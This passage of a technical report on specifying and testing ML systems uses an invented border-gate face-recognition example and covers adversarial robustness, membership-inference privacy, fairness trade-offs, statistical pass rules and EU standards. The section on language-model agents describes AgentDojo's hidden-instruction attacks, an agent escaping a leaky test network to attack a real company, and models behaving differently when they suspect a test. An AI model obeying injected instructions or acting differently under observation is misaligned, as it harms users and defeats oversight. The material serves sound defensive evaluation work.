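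The original Armory is no longer under development and last received a code update in January 2024. A notice in *armory-testbed*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source software, directs users outside GARD to a successor, Armory-library. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes the successor as an ordinary Python package, so users can add it to their own programs instead of running a separate testbed.

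The successor has a narrower scope. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* says it specialises in evasion attacks, with poisoning and attacks that recover training data planned for later. The same page counts 73 code changes by three people in a year, a small team for software that others may depend on. An owner who wants to repeat an older speech or radar test may have to keep the old version running.

IBM's HEART, a selection of attacks and measures from ART, belongs to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of Pentagon test tools. The tools share an interface called MAITE, so testers can test the same model against attacks with HEART and against natural conditions with Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK). NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how to connect the toolkit, and Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025) lists a 2026 presentation about simulated water droplets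 on the lens of a ship-detection camera.

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* defines robust performance over all images and adversarial performance over only those the model classified correctly before the attack. It suggests measuring robustness by subtracting either from clean accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right before the attack and 60 of the same 80 afterwards, robust accuracy is 60% and adversarial accuracy is 75%. Subtracting robust accuracy gives the correct loss of 20 points, while subtracting adversarial accuracy understates it as five.

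The other trap is in HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, where a detector gets a perfect mAP of 1 on five drone photographs. The code scores the detector against its own confident detections, so the result would be 1 even if the detector had mistaken every car for a boat. The score is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much an attack changes the output, but the tutorial is wrong to suggest that it confirms the detector works.

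Armory and HEART also take their attacks from ART. ART's version of APGD did poorly in the AttackBench comparison, so testers still have to check each attack on a model with known robustness.

DARPA has since moved towards attacks on whole systems. Through its SABER programme, it plans to combine physical attacks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. In a presentation to prospective bidders, DARPA (2025) said that no Defense Department organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams.

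### Suites for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads messages, runs programs and takes actions through other software, so testers need a working environment instead of a set of stored inputs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four environments: an office workspace, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read during the task. The suite has 97 tasks and 629 security tests.

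The fields of an Armory scenario still apply to an agent. The attacker's objective might be to send money to another account, and the capability is control over one email or web page. The metrics have to include how often the attacker succeeds and how many tasks the agent completes with and without the attack. If they covered only the attacker's success rate, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

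A specification for testing agents also has to cover isolation. An altered photograph in a test set can't harm anyone, but an agent with an internet connection can act on real systems. For example, a security test might require an agent to break into the computers of an invented company. If someone has mistakenly left the test network connected to the internet, the agent may attack a real company instead.

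Telling a model that it is in a simulation gives no protection if the model can reach real systems from inside it. It can also distort the results, because a model that believes nothing is real may behave more recklessly than it would in use, and one that suspects a test may behave better. The owner should require the network to block every outside address the test doesn't need, and the testers should confirm this before each run by trying to reach a harmless outside server from inside the environment. The agent should have only fake passwords and accounts, so any it leaks are worthless. The specification should name a person who watches outgoing traffic and can stop the test, and someone who will warn the owners of any real system the agent reaches.

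## When one requirement undermines another

Suppose the gate's model passes its membership test but lets in impostors who wear printed spectacles, so the supplier retrains it on attacked photographs. The new model resists the spectacles, but the agency can no longer rely on the old membership result, because retraining may have made the model reveal more about the people in its training data. Retraining may also have widened the difference in errors between groups. An agency that sets each limit separately can end up requiring a combination that nobody knows how to achieve in one model.

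### Robust training and membership leakage

Adversarial training can make a model robust to small changes in its training images without making it equally robust to such changes in new images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, examined a robust CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 96% of adversarially perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed test images. An attacker can use that difference to infer whether an image was in the training set. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that making a model insensitive to small changes around its training inputs makes the model depend more on which inputs it was trained on.

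Song and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at several L∞ budgets and attacked each model at its own budget, using 8/255 for the ordinary model. The last column shows the result of the better of two membership attacks, tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Membership guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
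| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.7% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 91.2% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The better attack on the robust models perturbs the image before checking the model's confidence, which tends to stay high if the image was in the training data and to drop if it wasn't. On a set of face photographs of 38 people, perturbing the images first raised the attack's accuracy against an adversarially trained model from 61.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy against an ordinary model was 55.9%. A tester who reused a membership attack designed for ordinary models would miss part of the leak.

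Robust training doesn't always increase privacy leakage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attacker was at most 52.7% accurate against three models trained with certification methods, compared with 57.1% against an ordinary model. The three models fit their training data poorly, with training accuracy between 75% and 90%, so there was little for the attacker to detect. They were also 6 to 18 points less accurate than the ordinary model on test images.

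Song and colleagues measured only average accuracy, which can hide confident claims that a record was in the training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison with LiRA. Adversarially trained models still leaked more than ordinary ones, so the main finding from 2019 has held up. But the more robust of them didn't necessarily leak more, so the steady rise in the table isn't a general rule.

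Nobody has proved that making a model more robust must make it less private. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the trade-off to the "current generation" of robust training algorithms. *DeMem* (2024) described a correction against memorisation that substantially reduced LiRA's success on CIFAR-100 while reducing robustness only slightly. Jebreel and Sánchez used ordinary precautions to reduce the leak from non-robust models without reducing accuracy. A supplier who says the gate can't be both robust and private should first show that it has tried these methods.

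### Groups that lose most from a defence

In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial training can widen the accuracy gaps between classes. Some of this widening can be unavoidable. If ε is the perturbation budget and two images from different classes differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel value, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The model can assign that image only one class, so it can't be robust on both originals. A class with many images in such pairs will have lower robust accuracy however the developers train the model. Testers can look for these pairs in their own data. If they find none at the chosen budget, this argument doesn't explain the gap, and a different training method may reduce it.

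The privacy loss from robust training can also vary by class. In Song and colleagues' study, the best attack on the robust CIFAR-10 model correctly inferred training-set membership for 91% of cat pictures but only 69% of car pictures.

Differentially private training can also reduce accuracy most for small groups, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). This happens because the training caps each record's influence and adds noise. In an invented example, a training step uses 500 photographs, five of them from a rare group that the model handles badly. Each of the five pulls the parameters with a strength of 10, and each of the others with a strength of 1. A cap of 1 cuts the rare group's combined pull from 50 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Noise with a typical size of 8 would have had little effect on a pull of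 50, but it obscures a pull of 5. The noise partly averages out over many steps, but each extra step weakens the privacy guarantee.

*Why Train More?* (2023) supports this account. Records from an under-represented group had low memorisation scores when the paper's model was trained with a strict privacy guarantee. A record's memorisation score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. A low score shows that the model learned little from that particular record, but it doesn't measure accuracy for the group.

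For a record unlike any other, the conflict is provable. With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy implies

Pr(correct, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(correct, trained without it)

If models trained without a traveller's unusual photograph recognise it 20% of the time, adding it to the training data can raise this to at most 33% under any training algorithm that guarantees ε = 0.5. Adding similar photographs of ten people can raise the rate by a factor of up to e^(10ε), or about 148, so the guarantee hardly limits the model. The agency can therefore often ease the conflict by having the supplier collect more photographs of the group. Any loss of accuracy for a group with thousands of photographs comes from the capping and noise, and better algorithms might reduce it.

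### Fairness methods and privacy

Chang and Shokri (2021) found that making a model fairer made membership inference more successful. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that it made the same kind of attack less successful. The earlier study mostly used decision trees and tested a simple neural network on only one synthetic dataset. Tian and colleagues trained more than 400 neural networks to sort real face photographs into two classes.

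In their main experiment, the model classified photographs of celebrities as smiling or not smiling. They made it biased by taking 90% of the training photographs from one gender, then trained a fairer version on blends of photographs from both genders. This reduced the gap in equalised odds from 21.7 to 5.6 points. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5%, probably because the test set had equal numbers of men and women. They attacked each model separately, then gave the attacker both models' outputs.

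| Attack | Biased model | Fairer model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, guesses right | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Membership with LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Gender from the model's outputs, guesses right | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Gender from internal signals, guesses right | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

The fairer model leaked less about which photographs it was trained on because it was less confident about most of them. Its outputs also revealed less about gender, but its internal signals revealed almost as much as before. The fairness method would therefore add little protection to a gate that stores those signals.

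An attacker with both models can see how each score changed. The fairness method typically lowered scores for training photographs of the majority group and raised them for the minority, while scores for other people's photographs showed no such pattern. Having both models helped a lot in inferring gender but only slightly in ordinary membership inference, at 60.6% against 59.8% with the biased model alone. The LiRA figures are less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% for what appears to be the same experiment.

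An attacker can do this without stealing the two models, by saving an online service's answers before and after an update, or by complaining about bias and waiting for the company to fix it. An agency that orders a fairness fix should therefore have the old and new versions attacked together as well as separately. In the study, differentially private training at ε = 0.85 cut the success of the two-model attack on gender from 75.2% to 57.3%, but it also made the model less accurate.

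The two studies don't settle whether fairness helps or harms privacy in general, because they used different models, data and fairness methods. Tian and colleagues also cite work in which a different kind of fairness, treating similar individuals alike, made models that analyse networks more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

### How one attack can strengthen another

Separate tests can also understate the risk because an attacker may use the result of one attack in another. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* tested four such combinations on image classifiers. These are its results for one network design on CIFAR-10:

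| First attack | What it contributes | Second attack | Accuracy of second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | The share of a group in the training data, used to balance the attacker's own data | Attribute inference | 50.0% → 89.4% |
| Evasion | How much an image must change before the model errs | Membership inference | 66.4% → 85.1% |
| Evasion | The same distances, over a whole set of images | Property inference | 89.0% → 96.0% |
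| Property inference | A correction for how common the record's group is | Membership inference | 63.1% → 66.9% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit because the original attribute attack appears to have given the same answer every time, so almost any working attack would have beaten it. In the six cases where the original attack worked, the combination added only about two to eight points. The second row is more worrying for a gate, because a tester who measures robustness already computes these distances and an attacker can do the same. The target model was 22 points less accurate on test images than on training images, so a better-trained model would probably leak less.

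Differential privacy gave only partial protection. In one CIFAR-10 test, it held the ordinary membership attack to 52.9%, but adding the distances raised this to 65.9%. The study used values of ε from 10 to 50, which permit almost any leak, so the result doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee. Combining attacks doesn't always help the attacker. At ε = 10, adding the distances lowered the accuracy of property inference on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 61%.

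*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that attackers can infer membership from a model's explanations alone. If the gate shows the officer a map of the facial regions that lowered the score, the membership test should include an attacker who can see it. The agency could instead keep the map on the officer's screen and give travellers only a written reason.

### Forged evidence of membership

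Someone can also perturb an image to make a membership test give the wrong result. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, the forger makes faint changes to a photograph that was never in the training data, so that the model becomes unusually confident about it and the test counts it as a member. The forger could then falsely accuse the gate's supplier of training on private pictures, or of ignoring a request to delete them.

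The effect on LiRA was moderate. Its equal error rate, the error rate when false accusations and missed members are equally likely, rose from 36.7% to 41.9%, where 50% is guessing. A detector can often distinguish forged members from real ones because small changes to a forged member affect the model's loss less. Such a detector had an AUC of 0.91 with access to the model's internals and about 0.82 without. When forgers tried to hide this difference, the AUC fell as low as 0.59, but those forgeries had almost no effect on LiRA. A better forging method might avoid that trade-off.

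Suppliers have a simpler defence if they record a cryptographic fingerprint of every training photograph. They can then look up a disputed file instead of relying on a statistical test. The agency still needs to check that the record is complete, and a resized or recompressed copy won't match.

### What happens when developers combine defences

A supplier facing several requirements will probably add a defence for each. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues built software to test combinations of defences (*Landseer*, 2026). They examined 35 published defences, got 11 working in a common system, and tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with one small network.

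Of 15 pairs of techniques compared with earlier research, eight conflicted. Five of the conflicts involved adversarial training, which clashed with privacy noise added at deployment, with explanations, with the removal of hidden backdoors after training, and with two methods of proving who owns a model. Robustness and differential privacy also conflicted when developers applied privacy during training and robustness afterwards.

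The stage at which developers apply a defence can change the result. Removing suspicious records before adversarial training improved both defences' scores, whereas repairing the model after adversarial training caused a conflict. Order can also matter within a stage. When certain later defences were also applied, removing suspicious records before adding an ownership mark worked better than removing them afterwards. A specification therefore doesn't fully describe the model unless it gives the order of the defences.

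These interactions are hard to predict without experiments. One published method predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but its inventors' experiments showed a conflict, which Sharma and colleagues confirmed. Some of the milder conflicts may be due to chance, because Sharma and colleagues counted any change above 2% as interference, yet accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing published results. They also kept each defence's original training settings, which may have caused some of the conflicts. None of the pairs they report includes a fairness defence.

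### Testing one model against every requirement

The agency should require all results to come from the same final version of the model, with every defence switched on. Suppose it allows at most 1% of genuine travellers to be rejected, 5% of impostors in spectacles to get through, 1.1% of members to be identified at a 0.1% FPR, and a gap of one percentage point in wrongful rejections between age groups. The supplier has three versions (the numbers are invented):

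| Version | Genuine travellers rejected | Impostors admitted | Members identified | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 0.9% | 4% | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
| Adversarial training with differential privacy | 1.8% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 2.1 points |

At least one version meets each limit, but none meets all four. A supplier could truthfully report a pass on every requirement by taking the results from different versions. The full table also shows the agency how much each defence worsens the other results, which a report on the last version alone would not.

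Before testing, the agency should decide which limits are fixed, which it could relax, how far, and in return for what. Some conflicts, such as the one between fairness measures when base rates differ, are mathematical, and no supplier can remove them. For these, the agency has to relax a limit or change the conditions that cause the conflict. For conflicts seen only with current methods, it can first ask for a different defence, more data or a different order.

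In this example, the agency might have fixed the limits on impostors, wrongful rejections and the age gap, but agreed to let up to 2.5% of training-set members be identified if outsiders can't query the model. It could then buy the adversarially trained version, provided the supplier doesn't also sell that model as an online service. If the privacy limit were fixed too, perhaps because the training photographs came from asylum applications, the agency would have to reject all three versions and keep officers checking passports until the supplier had a better one.

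## Turning requirements into a pass or fail rule

When the agency compared the supplier's three versions, it treated each measured rate as exact. But each rate comes from a sample of photographs or people, and another sample would give a slightly different number. An acceptance rule therefore needs a threshold, a sample size, an allowance for chance and a named person who decides.

### What makes a requirement testable

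The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes engineers writing requirements for a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, no arm can comply. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the arm may hit anything missing from the list. According to the guidebook, good requirements are specific, consistent, and feasible.

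A separate Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, from February 2025, adds that a test must be feasible and affordable. Small changes in conditions can greatly change an AI system's results, so such a system may need far more testing than ordinary equipment.

One of the gate's draft requirements would take too much of officers' time to test. It was that the officer's explanation map raise the share of impostors admitted by no more than one percentage point. Suppose officers admit 10% of impostors with or without the map. To have a 90% chance of showing that the rise is below one point, the agency would need about 15,400 decisions about impostors with the map and as many without it. At a minute each, these would take more than 500 hours. A limit of three points would need about 1,700 decisions of each kind, which is feasible.

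The February guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify whether the system has to match the average person or the best one, or whether it has to match people's typical or peak performance. For example, officers might admit 12% of disguised impostors on average and 20% at the end of a night shift, while the best officer admits 3%. A gate that admits 8% would then do better than the average officer but worse than the best one. The agency can use the officers' results to justify a limit, but it should write the limit as a number.

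### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model must have a robust accuracy above 60%, and it scores 62%. To allow for chance, testers calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. If they repeated the whole test many times with new images, the bound would be below the true value about 95% of the time. For a measured share p on n images, it is approximately

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Images | Measured robust accuracy | Lower bound | Verdict |
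|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 59.5% | Fail |
| 4,000 | 62% | 60.7% | Pass |

The failure on 1,000 images shows only that the test was too small to rule out a true score below 60%. A model whose true score is 62% would pass about 36% of the time with 1,000 images and 83% with 4,000. It would need about 5,100 images for a 90% chance of passing, while a model with a true score of 65% would need only 800. Suppliers whose models are close to the limit therefore have good reason to pay for a larger test.

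The bound accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not for a weak attack. Testing with a weak attack overestimates the model's robustness, and using a million images would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The formula also assumes that the photographs are unrelated. If 1,000 photographs show 100 travellers ten times each, and the results for two photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the test is only as informative as one with 270 unrelated photographs.

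A perfect test score can be weak evidence when failures are rare. A gate that lets in 1% of impostors has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

The limit on ordinary impostors was 5 false matches in 10,000. To prove that the true rate is no higher, the agency could allow:

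| Attempts by random impostors | Most false matches allowed |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 12 |

The gate that passed the report's first invented test with 4 false matches in 10,000 would fail this one because its true rate of false matches could be as high as 9 in 10,000.

Membership inference needs large samples for the same reason. If 10 of 10,000 non-members score above the attack's threshold, the measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. If it is 0.05%, a positive result from an attack that finds 1.1% of members is twice as strong as evidence of membership as the agency meant to allow. Testers should set the threshold on one set of non-members and check it on another, each with at least 10,000 people.

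### Many tests and many chances to fail

When the agency has to prove that a model is biased, running more tests raises the chance of rejecting a fair one. Suppose it rejects a model if any group's error rate is significantly worse than the rest, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A model with equal error rates across 60 groups then has about a 95% chance of failing at least one test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups.

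If the rule instead requires evidence that the model meets every limit, extra tests don't make it easier for a bad model to pass. A model that breaks one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. However, good models fail more often as tests are added. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 90% requires a large enough sample in each test to give the model a 99.5% chance of passing it.

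Allowing retries makes a bad model more likely to pass. If a supplier submits 20 retrained versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The agency should limit the number of submissions and test each one on new photographs.

Trying more attacks on the same image needs no statistical correction, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because any altered image that fools it is a real failure. Physical tests are different because the camera's view changes each time. If testers try 30 spectacle designs ten times each and report only the best result, some of the winning design's success will be luck, so they should test it again on new volunteers.

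### Fixing the rule before the test

Fixing the rule before testing stops a supplier from picking whichever ε or fairness measure its model passes. The choice of ε or fairness measure changed the ranking of the four robust training methods and the verdict on the baggage-search model.

However, if a rule lists every attack in advance, the supplier can train against them. If a gate is tested only with 30 known spectacle designs, its supplier could teach the model to recognise those designs. The supplier might do so without meaning to cheat, by fixing whatever the test finds. A list written in advance also cannot include the adaptive attack needed to test a new defence.

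The agency can avoid both problems by fixing the threat model, the threshold and the sample size while letting testers choose the attack. Testers may use any method within the attacker's permitted knowledge and actions, including one invented after the supplier signed the contract. The rule should still require a few standard attacks as a minimum, because otherwise a tester who made little effort to attack a model could pass it.

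Suppliers can fairly object that an open test depends on the tester's skill, so one bidder may face a better attack than another. The agency can give testers the same hours and computing budget for every bidder, and try any attack that succeeds against one model on all the others. It should also give each supplier the inputs that fooled its model, so the supplier can check that they were within the limits.

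Sometimes the threat model turns out to be wrong. If criminals start using silicone masks during the procurement, the agency shouldn't buy a gate that fails against them just because the rule mentions only spectacles. It should change the rule openly, record why, and retest every bidder.

### Ranking the attacks to test

Testers can't give every attack equal effort. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a tool that ranks attacks on a particular system by a particular attacker. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what the attacker can do and how much each kind of harm would matter. The tool converts the answers into feasibility and impact scores, and takes each attack's typical success rate from published research on similar systems. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood L, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and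 then calculates

risk = 10 × [1 − (1 − L for digital) × (1 − L for physical)] × impact

For the gate, printed spectacles might have a likelihood of 0.32 as a physical attack and 0.09 as a digital one. With an impact of 0.9, the risk is about 3.4 out of 10. (These inputs are invented.)

In the study's main example, a shopping site uses a model to decide which product reviews to show first, and the attacker poses as a customer. Submitting many versions of a review and watching where each one appeared scored 5.98, and using a substitute model to write a review that would rank highly scored 5.59. Attacks that slowed the system down or copied the model scored below 3.

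Three specialists rated the accuracy of the rankings for six real systems at 9 out of 10 on average. They saw the tool's results before rating them, so the scores show that the rankings looked plausible but don't show whether the specialists would have reached the same rankings independently. The success rates are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from papers and got an average accuracy score of 0.8 when the researchers checked 50 records.

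The scores are useful for ordering attacks but not as pass marks. The tool rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on each system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0, so a score of 6 for one gate isn't comparable with a 6 for another. Teams that build their own version should also check the impact formula, because as printed it gives more harmful attacks lower scores, the opposite of what the text describes.

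Shapira and colleagues also show how to update the ranking after the owner adds a defence. Using published results for adversarial training, they cut the top score for the review system from 5.98 to 1.80. An agency that skipped the attack because of the lower score would be assuming that the defence works, which the test is meant to check. The agency should rank the attacks as if the system had no defences.

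### Who may set or waive a threshold

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Defense Department, has developers first write down their claims about a system. They also specify the evidence each claim needs and how stakeholders will review and accept it. The system counts as assured only once stakeholders accept the overall claim that it will do its job without unacceptable risk. The framework sets no thresholds and doesn't say who should fill each role. When the developer is also the seller, as with the gate, the buyer should set the criteria.

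There are good reasons to allow some waivers. According to the February 2025 Department of Defense guidebook, programmes will sometimes accept a result below one threshold because the system does better than required elsewhere and the mission still succeeds. For instance, an agency might accept a gate that admits slightly too many disguised impostors if an officer watches every traveller at that terminal. If waivers were impossible, agencies would probably set looser limits from the start.

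The official responsible for border security should sign any waiver, because a project manager with an opening date to meet will be tempted to waive almost any failed requirement. Neither the testers nor the supplier should be able to grant one. The waiver should give the measured result, the reason, the extra safeguard and an expiry date, and the test report should still record a failure.

The agency can also approve the gate for some uses but not others. The guidebook on autonomous systems calls this task-based certification and compares it to people gaining qualifications one at a time. For example, the agency could use the gate in the airport hall while officers continue to check passports at the ferry terminal. Each site still needs measurable limits because, as the guidebook acknowledges, judgements of task performance can be subjective.

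### What the EU asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 10 requires them to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Neither article specifies a perturbation budget or a maximum gap between groups.

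These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems covered by EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That should make it easier to collect the sensitive labels that group comparisons need.

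European standards are meant to supply the detail. If the European Commission finds that a standard reflects the law accurately, it can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A standard on quality management was the first to reach this stage, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

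The standards that matter most for testing are less advanced. Public comment on the cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), closed on 14 July 2026. The draft covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, and is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. Robustness became a separate project only on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body.

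The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for comment in October. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), it requires providers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their error tolerances before testing. Providers record all this in a "bias profile", and the tests must show that the system is acceptable. They must test the data and the system's outputs, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

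The draft would stop a provider from choosing a tolerance after seeing the results, but not from choosing a lenient one beforehand. Napolitano objects that only providers and authorities will see the bias profile. The agency has more power as a customer, because it can require a bias profile in the contract and publish it even if the gate falls outside the high-risk list.

On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies write AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

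### The completed specification for the gate

The numbers here are illustrative. All results must come from one final version of the model. The model meets a limit only if both the measured value and its 95% confidence bound are within that limit.

| Part | Test | Limit | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impostors | Passports paired with other travellers at random | 5 in 10,000 admitted | 40,000 pairs |
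| Genuine travellers | Passports paired with their owners, weighted by each site's traffic | Under 1% rejected | 40,000 pairs |
| Perturbation | Impostors in printed spectacles covering up to 6% of the face image. The attacker has the model and three tries, and testers may use any method | 5% admitted, at every site and for every group of passport holders | 4,000 simulated attempts per group at each site, and 1,000 physical attempts per site |
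| Membership inference | At least LiRA and RMIA, with full confidence scores and a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 1.1% of members found, or 2.5% if no outsider can query the model | 10,000 members and 20,000 non-members |
| Attribute inference | Guessing nationality from a photograph, surname and age, with 500 complete records of other people | Precision 5 points above the best guess without the model | The 1,000 most confident guesses in each of four separate samples |
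| Property inference | Estimating one nationality's share of the training photographs | Average error at least 90% of that from published traveller statistics | 50 models, ten at each of five known shares |
| Bias | Wrongful rejections in ten groups defined by age and sex, each compared with all other travellers | 1 point higher, and twice the rate | 4,000 genuine travellers per group |
| Explanation | Officers' decisions with and without the map, after the map passes the faithfulness, randomisation and stability checks | At least 10 points more genuine travellers admitted, and at most 3 points more impostors | 1,000 genuine travellers and 2,000 impostors in each half of the trial |
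| Environments | Airport hall, car lane in low sun, ferry terminal at night | The perturbation limit applies at each site separately | As in the perturbation row |

Attribute inference needs four samples of 1,000 guesses each, because with only one, a model that leaked nothing would still fail more than a quarter of the time. With all four, it would almost always pass. Property inference may be the most demanding test in the table, since the supplier has to train 50 extra models unless it publishes the nationality shares.

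The perturbation row is stricter than it looks because a gate must pass 30 simulated tests, one for each combination of ten groups and three sites. A gate that truly admits 4% of disguised impostors in every combination has about a 93% chance of passing each test but, if the results are independent, only about a 12% chance of passing all 30. The adversarially trained version that looked acceptable at 4% would therefore probably fail. A gate that admits 2% would almost certainly pass, so the supplier should aim for that rate before submitting a model.
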